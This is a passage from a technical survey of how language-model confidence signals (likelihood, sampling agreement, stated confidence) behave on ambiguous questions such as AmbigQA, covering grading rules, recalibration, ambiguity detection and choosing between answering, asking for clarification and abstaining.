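Sampling agreement went from slightly too high to 26 points too low. Stated confidence and P(True) barely changed and remained too high, but the gap narrowed because accuracy rose. Extra correct answers can therefore make one confidence signal look worse and another look better without the model knowing anything more. Sampling agreement fell more for the 70B model (15 points) than for the 8B version (6 points). Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the valid answers and so alternate among them more.

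Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the different sampled answers, which improved calibration when they mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers. Adding suits the any-meaning rule because the sum is the same whichever valid answer the model gives. However, a model that splits its probability between a right answer and a wrong one would also receive a high sum. The sum would be misleading under the intended-meaning rule too, because an asker who wants one player's total isn't helped by the model knowing the other player's.

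MACE's results may overstate how much this matters on AmbigQA, because MACE's questions are clear, while *MAQA* suggests that a model often settles on one meaning of an AmbigQA question. Goloburda and colleagues found that models were underconfident when a clear question had many valid answers, and overconfident when a question was unclear and they committed to one reading.

No formula applied to the samples alone can fully correct for this. Tomov and colleagues compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, and divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

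$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

Cross-entropy, the average surprise at the true answers under the model's distribution $p$, is the sum of two terms. The entropy $H(p^*)$ of the true answer distribution $p^*$ is the part due to the question having several answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$. For any $p$, this divergence is zero for one possible $p^*$ and large for another. A 6-to-4 split between two answers could come from a model that perfectly reflects an ambiguous question, or from one that is unsure about a clear question and gave the correct answer only four times. Telling these cases apart requires information about the question itself.

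### Missing and surplus reference answers

AmbigQA's lists are incomplete, so in practice the any-meaning rule accepts only the meanings that the annotators found. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 10% of its correct answers are missing from the references. The grader then accepts only 72% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, so the model appears overconfident by 0.08. In general, if a share $m$ of correct answers is missing, the apparent overconfidence at confidence $c$ is $c \times m$. It is therefore largest for the most confident answers, where real overconfidence would be most worrying.

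Recalibrating on grades that mark correct answers wrong would teach the model to lower its confidence in correct answers. The effect may also differ between groups of questions. If annotators missed more answers about obscure topics, a model could appear especially overconfident about those topics even if it were equally well calibrated on all topics.

Datasets that record a single answer per question probably understate accuracy more than those that record several. In a sample of 50 AmbigQA questions, Min and colleagues' system correctly answered 13 of the 20 that had one reference answer (65%). Leading systems scored about 42% on NQ-Open, where many questions have unmarked alternative meanings. Min and colleagues conclude that NQ-Open may substantially understate accuracy. However, the sample is very small, and the questions with one answer may have been easier.

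Long lists of references can cause the opposite error, because each added reference gives an imperfect automatic grader another chance to accept a wrong answer. If a grader had a 5% chance of wrongly matching an answer to any one reference, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept a wrong answer 19% of the time with four references. These false matches would make the model look less overconfident on the most ambiguous questions. Measuring the net effect of missing references and false matches requires people to check a sample of grades, ideally from both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

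### Calibration when people disagree

Classification research has faced a similar problem for longer. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, and the reference is often the label most annotators chose. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that measuring calibration against this majority label makes no sense if people have good reasons to disagree.

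On one definition, a model is perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match the shares of people who choose each label. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, the ideal model gives the first label a probability of 0.6. Grading against the majority label makes this prediction correct every time. Accuracy is then 100% while confidence is 60%, so the ideal model has a calibration error of 0.4.

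Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An earlier group of five annotators had been divided on these pairs. On one part of the dataset, an "oracle" that reported the exact human vote shares had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had 0.14, so by ECE it was better calibrated than the oracle.

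They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human vote shares for each item. One such measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)|$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the model's probability for label $c$ and $\pi_c(x)$ is the share of people who chose it. Recalibrating RoBERTa reduced its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Most of the apparent improvement was in predicting the majority label rather than in matching the share of people who chose each label.

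The argument does not quite show that ECE against a majority label is meaningless, because the chance that a label matches the majority is well defined and a model could report it accurately. ECE tests this chance, while the oracle reports the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the label. The mistake is to use one as a measure of the other, much as it would be to grade answers under the any-meaning rule and present the confidence as the chance of satisfying the asker.

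### What majority labels do to temperature scaling

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate expected calibration error (ECE) using a label drawn at random from each item's annotator judgments, then average the results over 100 such draws. This "true-label" ECE measures how closely a model's confidence matches the chance that a random annotator agrees with its answer.

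They use it to study temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides a model's raw scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Developers choose the value that best predicts the labels in a calibration set. When 70% of annotators choose the same label on each item in a group, fitting to the majority labels favors a confidence close to 1 on those items, which pulls $T$ down. The best fit to all the annotators' judgments is a confidence of 0.7, which pulls $T$ up if the model's confidence is above that. Majority labels therefore lead to a temperature that is too low and a confidence that is too high to reflect how much people disagree.

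A small artificial dataset shows the effect, with two groups of items whose labels are undisputed and one group whose labels split 70–30. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the ordinary ECE from 0.033 to 0.011 but increased the true-label ECE from 0.063 to 0.096. A developer who looked only at the ordinary ECE would have thought calibration had improved.

Tao and colleagues then tested two models on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and ChaosNLI supplies the sentence pairs. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain images of skin conditions. The table gives the true-label ECE for one model per dataset:

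| Dataset | Before recalibration | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| ISIC 2019 | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.098 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.346 | 0.223 | 0.051 |

Temperature scaling on majority labels helped on these datasets, unlike on the artificial one, but it left much more error than necessary. On CIFAR-10H it produced a temperature of 2.03, compared with 3.18 when fitted to all the judgments. More flexible recalibration methods did not solve the problem when fitted to majority labels. The best method that used all the judgments reduced the true-label ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling.

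The results on skin conditions are less convincing than the others because the annotators were simulated. Tao and colleagues generated the annotators' disagreements from estimates of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, so every image with the same diagnosis had the same pattern of disagreement. In reality, some images are much harder to diagnose than others.

Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen judgment per item gave almost the same ECE as using all the judgments, differing by at most 0.006. Individual labels are noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of items, so collecting fewer judgments per item could make better evaluations much cheaper.

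### How far this carries over to open questions

These experiments concern classifiers with three to ten labels, but the bias should have the same direction on open questions. If a developer tunes confidence on AmbigQA using the any-meaning rule, the best-fitting confidence for the answer about Clay Matthews is 0.90, although the chance of satisfying the asker is 0.54. The bias could be larger than in classification, because the any-meaning rule accepts answers to unlikely meanings, while a majority label counts the minority choice as wrong.

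The numbers do not apply to open questions, however, because temperature scaling needs a score for every possible answer and an open question has no fixed list of answers. An evaluator can group sampled answers by meaning and treat the groups as labels, as Tomov and colleagues do, but the groups depend on which answers the model generated. To calibrate stated confidence, a developer would instead have to fit a function that maps the number the model writes to the chance that its answer is correct.

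AmbigQA also has no direct equivalent of the annotators' vote shares, because its workers searched for every valid answer instead of choosing the one they thought the asker wanted. Estimating $P(d \mid q)$ from the differences between their lists would confuse how hard an answer is to find with how unlikely people are to want it.

The finding about single judgments suggests a more practical way to test calibration under the intended-meaning rule. It could be enough to record what one real asker meant by each of a few thousand questions and grade the model's answers against that, without knowing the probability of every meaning.

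NQ-Open's original answers already give a rough indication of which meaning people usually intend. Min and colleagues point out that a single recorded answer can be seen as one sample from a distribution over several valid answers. Grading against that answer would penalize a model for confidently choosing an uncommon meaning. But the answers came from annotators rather than the people who asked the questions, and the annotators took them from a Wikipedia page that Google's search had already selected. The score would partly measure whether the model's interpretation matches the one that Google's search results favor.

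## How well confidence signals track correctness on ambiguous questions

Later work on confidence and ambiguity often starts from a 2023 experiment by Cole and colleagues, who used PaLM, a Google model that is now far out of date. On clear questions, likelihood and agreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On AmbigQA, agreement worked almost as well as on clear questions, but likelihood worked much worse.

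### Interpreting the question before answering

Cole and colleagues used a method they call disambiguate-then-answer, in which the model, PaLM, rewrites the question to be more specific and then answers it. Asked where the new *Fallout* game takes place, for example, the model might rewrite the question to name *Fallout 76* and then answer "Appalachia". Only some of the worked examples in the prompt included a rewrite, so PaLM could either rewrite a new question or answer it directly.

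For each question, PaLM produced a greedy answer and ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. The samples could differ in both interpretation and answer. Cole and colleagues compared only the final answers, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so two samples with different interpretations counted as agreeing if their answers matched. They also tried a model trained to recognize equivalent answers in different words, but this did not meaningfully improve calibration.

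The comparison covered likelihood, sampling repetition and sampling diversity. It excluded a version of P(True) that had done badly on unambiguous questions and was hard to adapt to questions with several meanings.

### Likelihood and agreement on AmbigQA

The table shows the results for PaLM, with answers to AmbigQA graded under the any-meaning rule:

| Questions | Signal | AUROC | ECE | C@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
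| Natural Questions, unambiguous (51.7% correct) | Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| | Sampling diversity | 0.814 | 0.152 | 44.8% |
| | Sampling repetition | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| AmbigQA (44.8% correct) | Likelihood | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| | Sampling diversity | 0.767 | 0.114 | 16.1% |
| | Sampling repetition | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |

Repetition ranked answers almost as well on AmbigQA as on the unambiguous questions. Its C@80 still fell by 19 percentage points, partly because PaLM answered fewer questions correctly. Diversity had a slightly lower ECE than repetition on AmbigQA, but it was much less useful for choosing which questions to answer.

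These differences do not isolate the effect of ambiguity. Only 53% of the questions in the AmbigQA test were ambiguous, and Cole and colleagues give no separate results for them. The prompt for unambiguous questions was also different, with four worked examples and no interpretations. The interpretations made some outputs longer, which Cole and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for likelihood. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, the likelihood of the whole output is 0.12.

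The results under strict grading, which applies the stated-meaning rule, suggest that likelihood was too low. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points while the confidence scores stayed the same, and the ECE of likelihood fell by the same amount, from 0.316 to 0.287. Lower accuracy can reduce ECE by that much only if confidence was too low wherever the grades changed. If likelihood was too low throughout, it averaged about 0.13 for answers that were right 45% of the time.

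Repetition had the opposite problem. Its ECE rose from 0.120 to 0.147 under strict grading, so its confidence was mostly too high where grades changed. This is surprising because a model that splits its samples between two valid answers should look underconfident under the any-meaning rule. The low temperature may partly explain this. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the likelier one 69% of the time. AmbigQA's missing reference answers would also make the model look more overconfident than it was.

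Repetition was still the best signal for ranking answers under strict grading. On AmbigQA, it had an AUROC of 0.812 and a C@80 of 20.6%, compared with 0.724 and 12.4% for likelihood.

SituatedQA, whose questions leave out a date or place, was harder. PaLM answered about 36% of its questions correctly under the any-meaning rule. Repetition again had the highest AUROC, about 0.80 for both the temporal and the geographical questions, but its C@80 was below 14%. Under strict grading, no signal let PaLM answer even 5% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A signal can therefore rank answers well but be of little use for selective answering if the model answers too few questions correctly.

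### Instruction tuning, model size and the number of samples

Cole and colleagues repeated the test with Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Its accuracy on AmbigQA was 57.6%. With repetition as the confidence signal, it could answer 52.9% of the questions at 80% accuracy, twice as many as PaLM. Repetition's AUROC fell from 0.821 with PaLM to 0.794 with Flan-PaLM, so the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than a better confidence signal. With likelihood as the signal, Flan-PaLM could answer only 27.3% of the questions at 80% accuracy, and its ECE was 0.356.

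On the unambiguous questions, likelihood had the best AUROC (0.833, against 0.797 for sampling repetition) and the lowest ECE (0.098, against 0.137). A developer who chose a signal for Flan-PaLM by testing only clear questions would probably have picked likelihood, which did worst on AmbigQA.

Smaller versions of PaLM were much less accurate, but repetition ranked their answers about as well. On AmbigQA, repetition had an AUROC of 0.814 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.821 for the one with 540 billion. C@80 was 0.4% for the smaller model and 26.2% for the larger one, because the smaller model answered only 14.8% of the questions correctly.

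Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first few samples. On AmbigQA, repetition had these results:

| Samples | AUROC | ECE | C@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.152 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.130 | 24.3% |
| 8 | 0.815 | 0.120 | 26.9% |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |

The number of samples limits how much confidence diversity can assign. Even when all samples agree, there is still one distinct answer, so the highest possible confidence is 0.67 with three samples and 0.9 with ten. Going from three samples to ten reduced diversity's ECE on AmbigQA from 0.297 to 0.114. On the unambiguous questions, however, its ECE was lowest with five samples (0.086) and rose to 0.152 with ten, so its good calibration on AmbigQA with ten samples may be partly luck. Diversity also assigns a confidence of 0.8 to both a 5–5 and a 9–1 split between two answers, which may be why it ranks answers less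 well.

Asking PaLM to write a long explanation before its short answer did not clearly help. Repetition's AUROC rose to 0.859 and its ECE fell to 0.061, but accuracy fell to 36.3% and C@80 was lower than with the ordinary prompt. Some responses reached the length limit before giving a short answer, and these failures are probably easy to detect because the samples disagree.

### Evidence from newer models

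Tomov and colleagues reach a much more negative conclusion about sampling. They prove that disagreement among samples is informative when a question has exactly one right answer. If the model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, it gives the right answer at most 0.5, so it must be missing knowledge. When a question has several right answers, low probabilities no longer imply missing knowledge, and existing uncertainty measures performed close to random on their ambiguous datasets.

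The conflict with Cole and colleagues is largely about what confidence should predict. Tomov and colleagues test whether a signal tracks how far the model's answers are from a reference distribution, not whether it predicts that a particular answer is valid. In their example about a princess in *Frozen*, if a model always says "Elsa", its answers agree perfectly and are always right under the any-meaning rule, but they are still far from the reference distribution, which gives Anna a third of the probability. Agreement among answers can therefore help predict whether an answer is valid without showing how well the model knows the range of valid answers.

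Some evidence suggests that confidence signals predict correctness less well on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty measures in 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and related models. The error rate rose clearly with uncertainty on questions with little ambiguity, but on highly ambiguous questions it was similar whether uncertainty was low or high.

In the same study, simple probabilities often did better on ambiguous data than semantic entropy, a popular measure that groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups. Scores run from 0 for discarding answers at random to 1 for discarding them in the ideal order. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a measure based on the highest probability of any sampled answer scored 0.48, and semantic entropy scored 0.42. CoCoA, which combines the probability of the greedy answer with its similarity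 to the samples, scored 0.54.

Likelihood also beat agreement when Goloburda and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1, using the same kind of score. On a mix of clear questions and questions that editors had made ambiguous, likelihood averaged 0.44 and a simple measure of agreement averaged 0.36. This does not directly contradict Cole and colleagues, because Goloburda's grader marked a response to an ambiguous question correct only if it asked for clarification. The models almost never asked and usually settled on one meaning. A model that does so consistently has high agreement on ambiguous questions, even though the grader marks those answers wrong.

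How well stated confidence tracked correctness varied widely between models. On the clear questions, it scored 0.86 for GPT-4.1 but 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the mixture with ambiguous questions, it was the best signal for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that some models can recognize missing information even when they answer anyway. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, it performed very poorly on questions with several correct answers. An average over models is therefore a poor guide to whether stated confidence will work for a particular model.

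All these scores measure ranking rather than calibration. Some 2026 studies measure calibration on commercial models, but with ordinary questions. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families on three difficult benchmarks. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the frequency of the chosen answer as its confidence. One version of this measure had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for most combinations of model and benchmark.

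Wang and colleagues choose the answer using one group of samples and measure its frequency in another. This avoids a bias that is likely to matter for ambiguous questions. If an evaluator picks the most common of several sampled answers and uses its frequency in the same samples as the confidence, the confidence is too high on average. For example, if a model gives two answers with equal probability, its confidence in each should be 0.5, but the more common answer in ten samples has an average frequency of 0.62. Cole and colleagues' repetition measure also avoids this bias, because the greedy answer is not one of the ten samples.

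*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining the stated confidence from several responses usually worked better than asking once. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, combining sometimes made calibration worse for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, probably because the models were already accurate and a few inconsistent responses lowered their confidence too much. The same could happen on ambiguous questions under the any-meaning rule, since responses can disagree and still all be correct.

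### Telling ambiguity apart from ignorance

Cole and colleagues tested whether PaLM could recognize ambiguous questions, which could let a system treat disagreement among samples differently when a question had several meanings. They checked whether the model wrote an interpretation before answering, counted how often its samples disagreed, and asked it directly to label questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. They also had ten samples vote on the label. The best method was 58% accurate, only slightly better than the 53% from calling every question ambiguous.

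Some research suggests that nearly all search queries are somewhat ambiguous, and that how ambiguous a query is depends on who interprets it. People who type a query usually believe they have given enough information. Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is also an unreliable sign of ambiguity, because the samples differ too when the model has learned none of the correct answers.

PaLM was no better at declining to answer. Cole and colleagues let it abstain by changing two of the six example answers in the prompt to "Unknown". It then answered 73.0% of the unambiguous questions with 60.4% accuracy, and 95.2% of the AmbigQA questions with 45.7% accuracy, even though the AmbigQA questions were harder for it. The option to abstain was almost useless on AmbigQA, because PaLM could answer about 99.6% of the questions at 45% accuracy with the ordinary prompt.

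The detector in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) did somewhat better by analyzing several lists of answers. It gave a model the question and a relevant passage, asked several times for all plausible answers, and counted how often each answer appeared. The counts were meant to distinguish a few frequent answers, which suggest several meanings, from many rare ones, which suggest mistakes.

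A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, made the final judgment. Its inputs measured how evenly the answers were spread, both with and without the rarer ones. Shi and colleagues created 720 training cases from only six labeled examples by using one example as the question and others as demonstrations, in different combinations and orders.

With Llama-2-70B, the detector was 70.8% accurate at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about stories. On ASQA, which is based on AmbigQA, it was 64.6% accurate, compared with 61.6% for a simple threshold on the spread of answers and about 50% for asking the model directly. Judging by the precision of random guesses, about 58% of the ASQA questions appear to have been ambiguous, so calling every question ambiguous would have been nearly as accurate as the threshold.

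Those results also depended on having the right passage. When Shi and colleagues used passages from a search system instead, accuracy on ASQA fell to 58.6%, about the same as calling every question ambiguous. The detector flagged 95% of the ambiguous questions, but also nearly all the clear ones.

Shi and colleagues also used the detector's output as a confidence signal. They counted a response as correct if it answered a clear question correctly or flagged an ambiguous one. On ASQA, the detector had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.28 for sampling agreement and 0.43 for stated confidence. This comparison favors the detector, because systems that cannot flag ambiguity fail every ambiguous question. The detector's Brier score of 0.239 was no better than the 0.237 it would have had by always reporting its overall accuracy of 61%. The published accuracy of 62% for sampling agreement on its most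 confident half of the questions is impossible, because with 25.5% correct overall, accuracy on half the questions cannot exceed 51%.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used predicted ambiguity to improve error prediction. They trained one small network for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, then weighted the two by the predicted chance that a question was ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51. When they combined all six uncertainty measures, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.57.

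One example question is how many levels *Pac-Man* has. Valid answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number of levels before the difficulty stops increasing). A predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance that the model's answer was wrong. A related method that used the ambiguity score estimated a chance of almost zero.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the predicted labels often helped more than the true ones. The clearest case is a measure based on how much a model's answers depend on answers it has already seen. On TriviaQA, the true labels left this measure's score almost unchanged at 0.20, while the predicted labels raised it to 0.57. The predicted labels probably contain other information about which questions are hard. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings using the same questions they reported results on, which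 may make the improvements look larger than they are.

### Training with ambiguity directions

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) presents DART (Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning), a method that uses a model's internal representation of ambiguity to train better-calibrated confidence. DART greatly reduced calibration error on AmbigQA, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of that reduction.

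The method starts with 907 pairs of sentences, each made up of an ambiguous sentence, such as "John and Anna are married", and a clear version, such as "John and Anna are married to each other". Nikas and colleagues record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for both sentences. For each type of ambiguity and each layer, they compute the ambiguity direction by subtracting the average activations for the clear sentences from the average for the ambiguous ones.

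They do this for four types of ambiguity. To choose a layer, they add or subtract the direction in the activations at different layers and measure how much this changes the model's answer to whether a sentence is ambiguous. They choose the layer where the effect on ambiguous sentences most exceeds the effect on clear ones.

Steering means adding a direction while the model is running. In one example, a model had called a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year unambiguous. With steering, it called the question slightly ambiguous but justified this by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama. The direction can therefore make a model express doubt without helping it find a real second meaning.

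DART instead trains the model, using a small set of added weights. The loss for each training question is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i}+\lambda_i\,\bigl\|(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_{0,i})\bigr\|^2$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i}$ is the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the model gives the reference answer a higher probability. In the other term, $\mathbf{h}_{0,i}$ and $\mathbf{h}_i$ are the activations of the original model and the model being trained. The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part of a change in activations that lies along the ambiguity directions, and $\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P}$ keeps the rest. This term therefore penalizes any change at that layer except along those directions.

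The weight $\lambda_i$ is the probability the model gives to the reference answer. When this probability is 0.9, the ordinary loss has a weight of only 0.1, so it does little to make the model more certain. When it is 0.1, the weights are reversed, and the model mostly learns the answer.

For AmbigQA, Nikas and colleagues divided the original training questions into 5,000 for fine-tuning and 5,036 for testing. The confidence signal was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, so the values are not directly comparable with Cole and colleagues'. They also used AUC-EURO, which measures how useful the confidence is for decisions compared with an ideal signal. The last column in the table measures how many words the answers share with the references. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

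| Method | Calibration error | AUC-EURO | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

The original model was severely overconfident. Its answers matched a reference 42.6% of the time and its calibration error was 0.543, so its average confidence was about 0.97 if it was overconfident throughout. PaLM's likelihood, by contrast, was far too low on AmbigQA. This difference is partly because Cole and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities, while Nikas and colleagues took their geometric mean.

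Ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 92% of DART's reduction in calibration error. DART's further advantage of 0.037 did not make the confidence noticeably more useful for decisions, as AUC-EURO was 0.778 compared with 0.777. DART's answers also overlapped less with the references than the ordinary fine-tuned model's answers did. A developer who needs an accurate confidence percentage might still prefer DART, but one who mainly wants to decide which answers to release would have little reason to.

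Nikas and colleagues included the random directions to test whether the improvement is specific to ambiguity. Calibration error with the random directions was 0.136, slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of directions mattered. But they caution that this does not prove that the chosen directions represent ambiguity itself. They did not compare the chosen directions with directions for uncertainty or difficulty, which might work as well or better. The sentence pairs also mostly concern ambiguous wording, while ambiguity in AmbigQA often depends on facts, such as a film having two release dates.

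Simpler recalibration methods, which adjust the confidence scores without retraining the model, also reduced calibration error substantially. Combining them with DART or ordinary fine-tuning often reduced the error further. DART's improvements were generally smaller for stated confidence, and some responses had no readable score, which complicates the comparison.

The fine-tuning and test questions both came from AmbigQA, so the improvement may not transfer to other ambiguous questions. Fine-tuning could have taught the model how often it is right on this kind of search query, or how AmbigQA's annotators write their answers. The test labels are also less reliable than those in the development set, because only one worker searched for the answers to each training question. Missing reference answers may explain some of the original model's apparent overconfidence, and some of the improvement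 may come from the model learning to expect these omissions.

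## Answering, abstaining or asking for clarification

AmbigQA can test whether a model abstains when it lacks the facts, but not whether it should abstain because a question is ambiguous. Every question has at least one reference answer, so under the any-meaning rule a model that knew every fact would never need to abstain. (PaLM rarely abstained, even when its prompt included "Unknown" as an example answer.) The dataset also does not record what kind of reply the person asking would have preferred. A clarifying question matches no reference answer, so an ordinary grader marks it wrong.

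### Choosing a reply

A model can reply to an ambiguous question with one answer, several answers that each state the interpretation they assume, a clarifying question or a refusal. One way to choose is to keep a probability for each thing the user might mean and pick the action with the highest expected value. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces this method to a 2000 paper by Paek and Horvitz.

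The value of asking a clarifying question has to account for the user's time. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores a conversation by the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer.

Suppose 60% of people who ask the earlier question about Clay Matthews's career sacks mean Clay Matthews III and 40% mean Clay Matthews Jr., and the model has a 90% chance of being right about either player. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. A clarifying question deducts 0.2 points, and the extra words needed to give both totals deduct 0.1.

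| Reply | Expected payoff | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for Matthews III, player not named | $0.54-0.46\lambda$ | 0.54 | 0.08 | −1.30 | −3.60 |
| Total for Matthews III, player named | $0.54-0.06\lambda$ | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both totals, players named | $0.80-0.10\lambda$ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Clarifying question, then an answer | $0.70-0.10\lambda$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
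| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the player lets people who meant the other one see that the answer is not for them. They gain nothing, but the answer does not mislead them. The reply then harms only the 6% of all askers who get a wrong total.

Ambiguity alone does not justify a refusal in this example. With a penalty of four points, a bare answer is much worse than refusing, but three other replies are better than refusing. Refusing becomes competitive only when the penalty reaches nine points, because there is a 10% chance that the model has its facts wrong. If the model were certain of both totals, giving both would be worth 0.9 at any penalty.

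As in the threshold rule, the penalty $\lambda$ sets the minimum probability of being right that makes a reply worth giving. Ignoring the user's time, this threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for the four penalties in the table. It applies to the probability that the whole reply is right, which is 0.54 for the bare answer and 0.90 for the two labeled totals. A system that applies its threshold only to the bare answer may therefore refuse when it should have given both labeled totals.

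Asking is worthwhile when it improves the expected result by more than it costs. If the most likely meaning has probability $m$ and the model is right about any meaning with probability $q$, asking instead of giving a bare answer gains

$$q(1-m)(1+\lambda)$$

before subtracting the cost of the question. With $m=0.6$ and a one-point penalty, the gain is 0.72. If 95% of askers meant Matthews III, it would be only 0.09, less than the 0.2 that the question costs. Listing every answer is cheap for two meanings but not for ten, where one well-chosen question would usually take less of the user's time.

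The best reply also depends on what the model knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Under their rule, a model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means, a model that knows only one should give it, and a model that knows neither should abstain.

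The rule fits the example above. If the model could not answer for Matthews Jr. and abstained whenever the user chose him, asking would be worth 0.10 at a four-point penalty. Giving the total for Matthews III and naming him would still be worth 0.30. However, Tang and colleagues do not count meanings that a model recognizes but cannot answer, so their rule does not cover when a model should mention that another film exists.

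In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,832 questions from the AmbigQA development set, grading each answer against one randomly chosen meaning of the question. Replacing the ambiguous questions with disambiguated rewrites raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but raised Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Clarifying a question helps little if the model does not know the answer to the clarified version.

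Listing all the plausible answers to an ambiguous question is also hard. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to do this and compared its list with the reference answers it could give when asked about each meaning separately. The list matched those answers exactly for 17% of 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and for 35% of 100 questions whose annotations the researchers had checked and improved. Some of the mismatches are therefore probably due to AmbigQA's labels.

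Under the any-meaning rule, the bare answer about Matthews III would be right in 90% of cases and take the user no extra time. It would score higher than giving both totals or asking for clarification. Developers who choose or train models using this rule therefore favor direct answers, even where those answers would serve users poorly.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie tested whether models that recognize ambiguity also ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, 575 of them labeled ambiguous, and gave them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. In one setting the models simply answered. In another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. For the third, a behavioral analysis, gpt-5-nano labeled the responses as answers, clarifying questions or refusals. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The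 table gives the results without passages, in percent:

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
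| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
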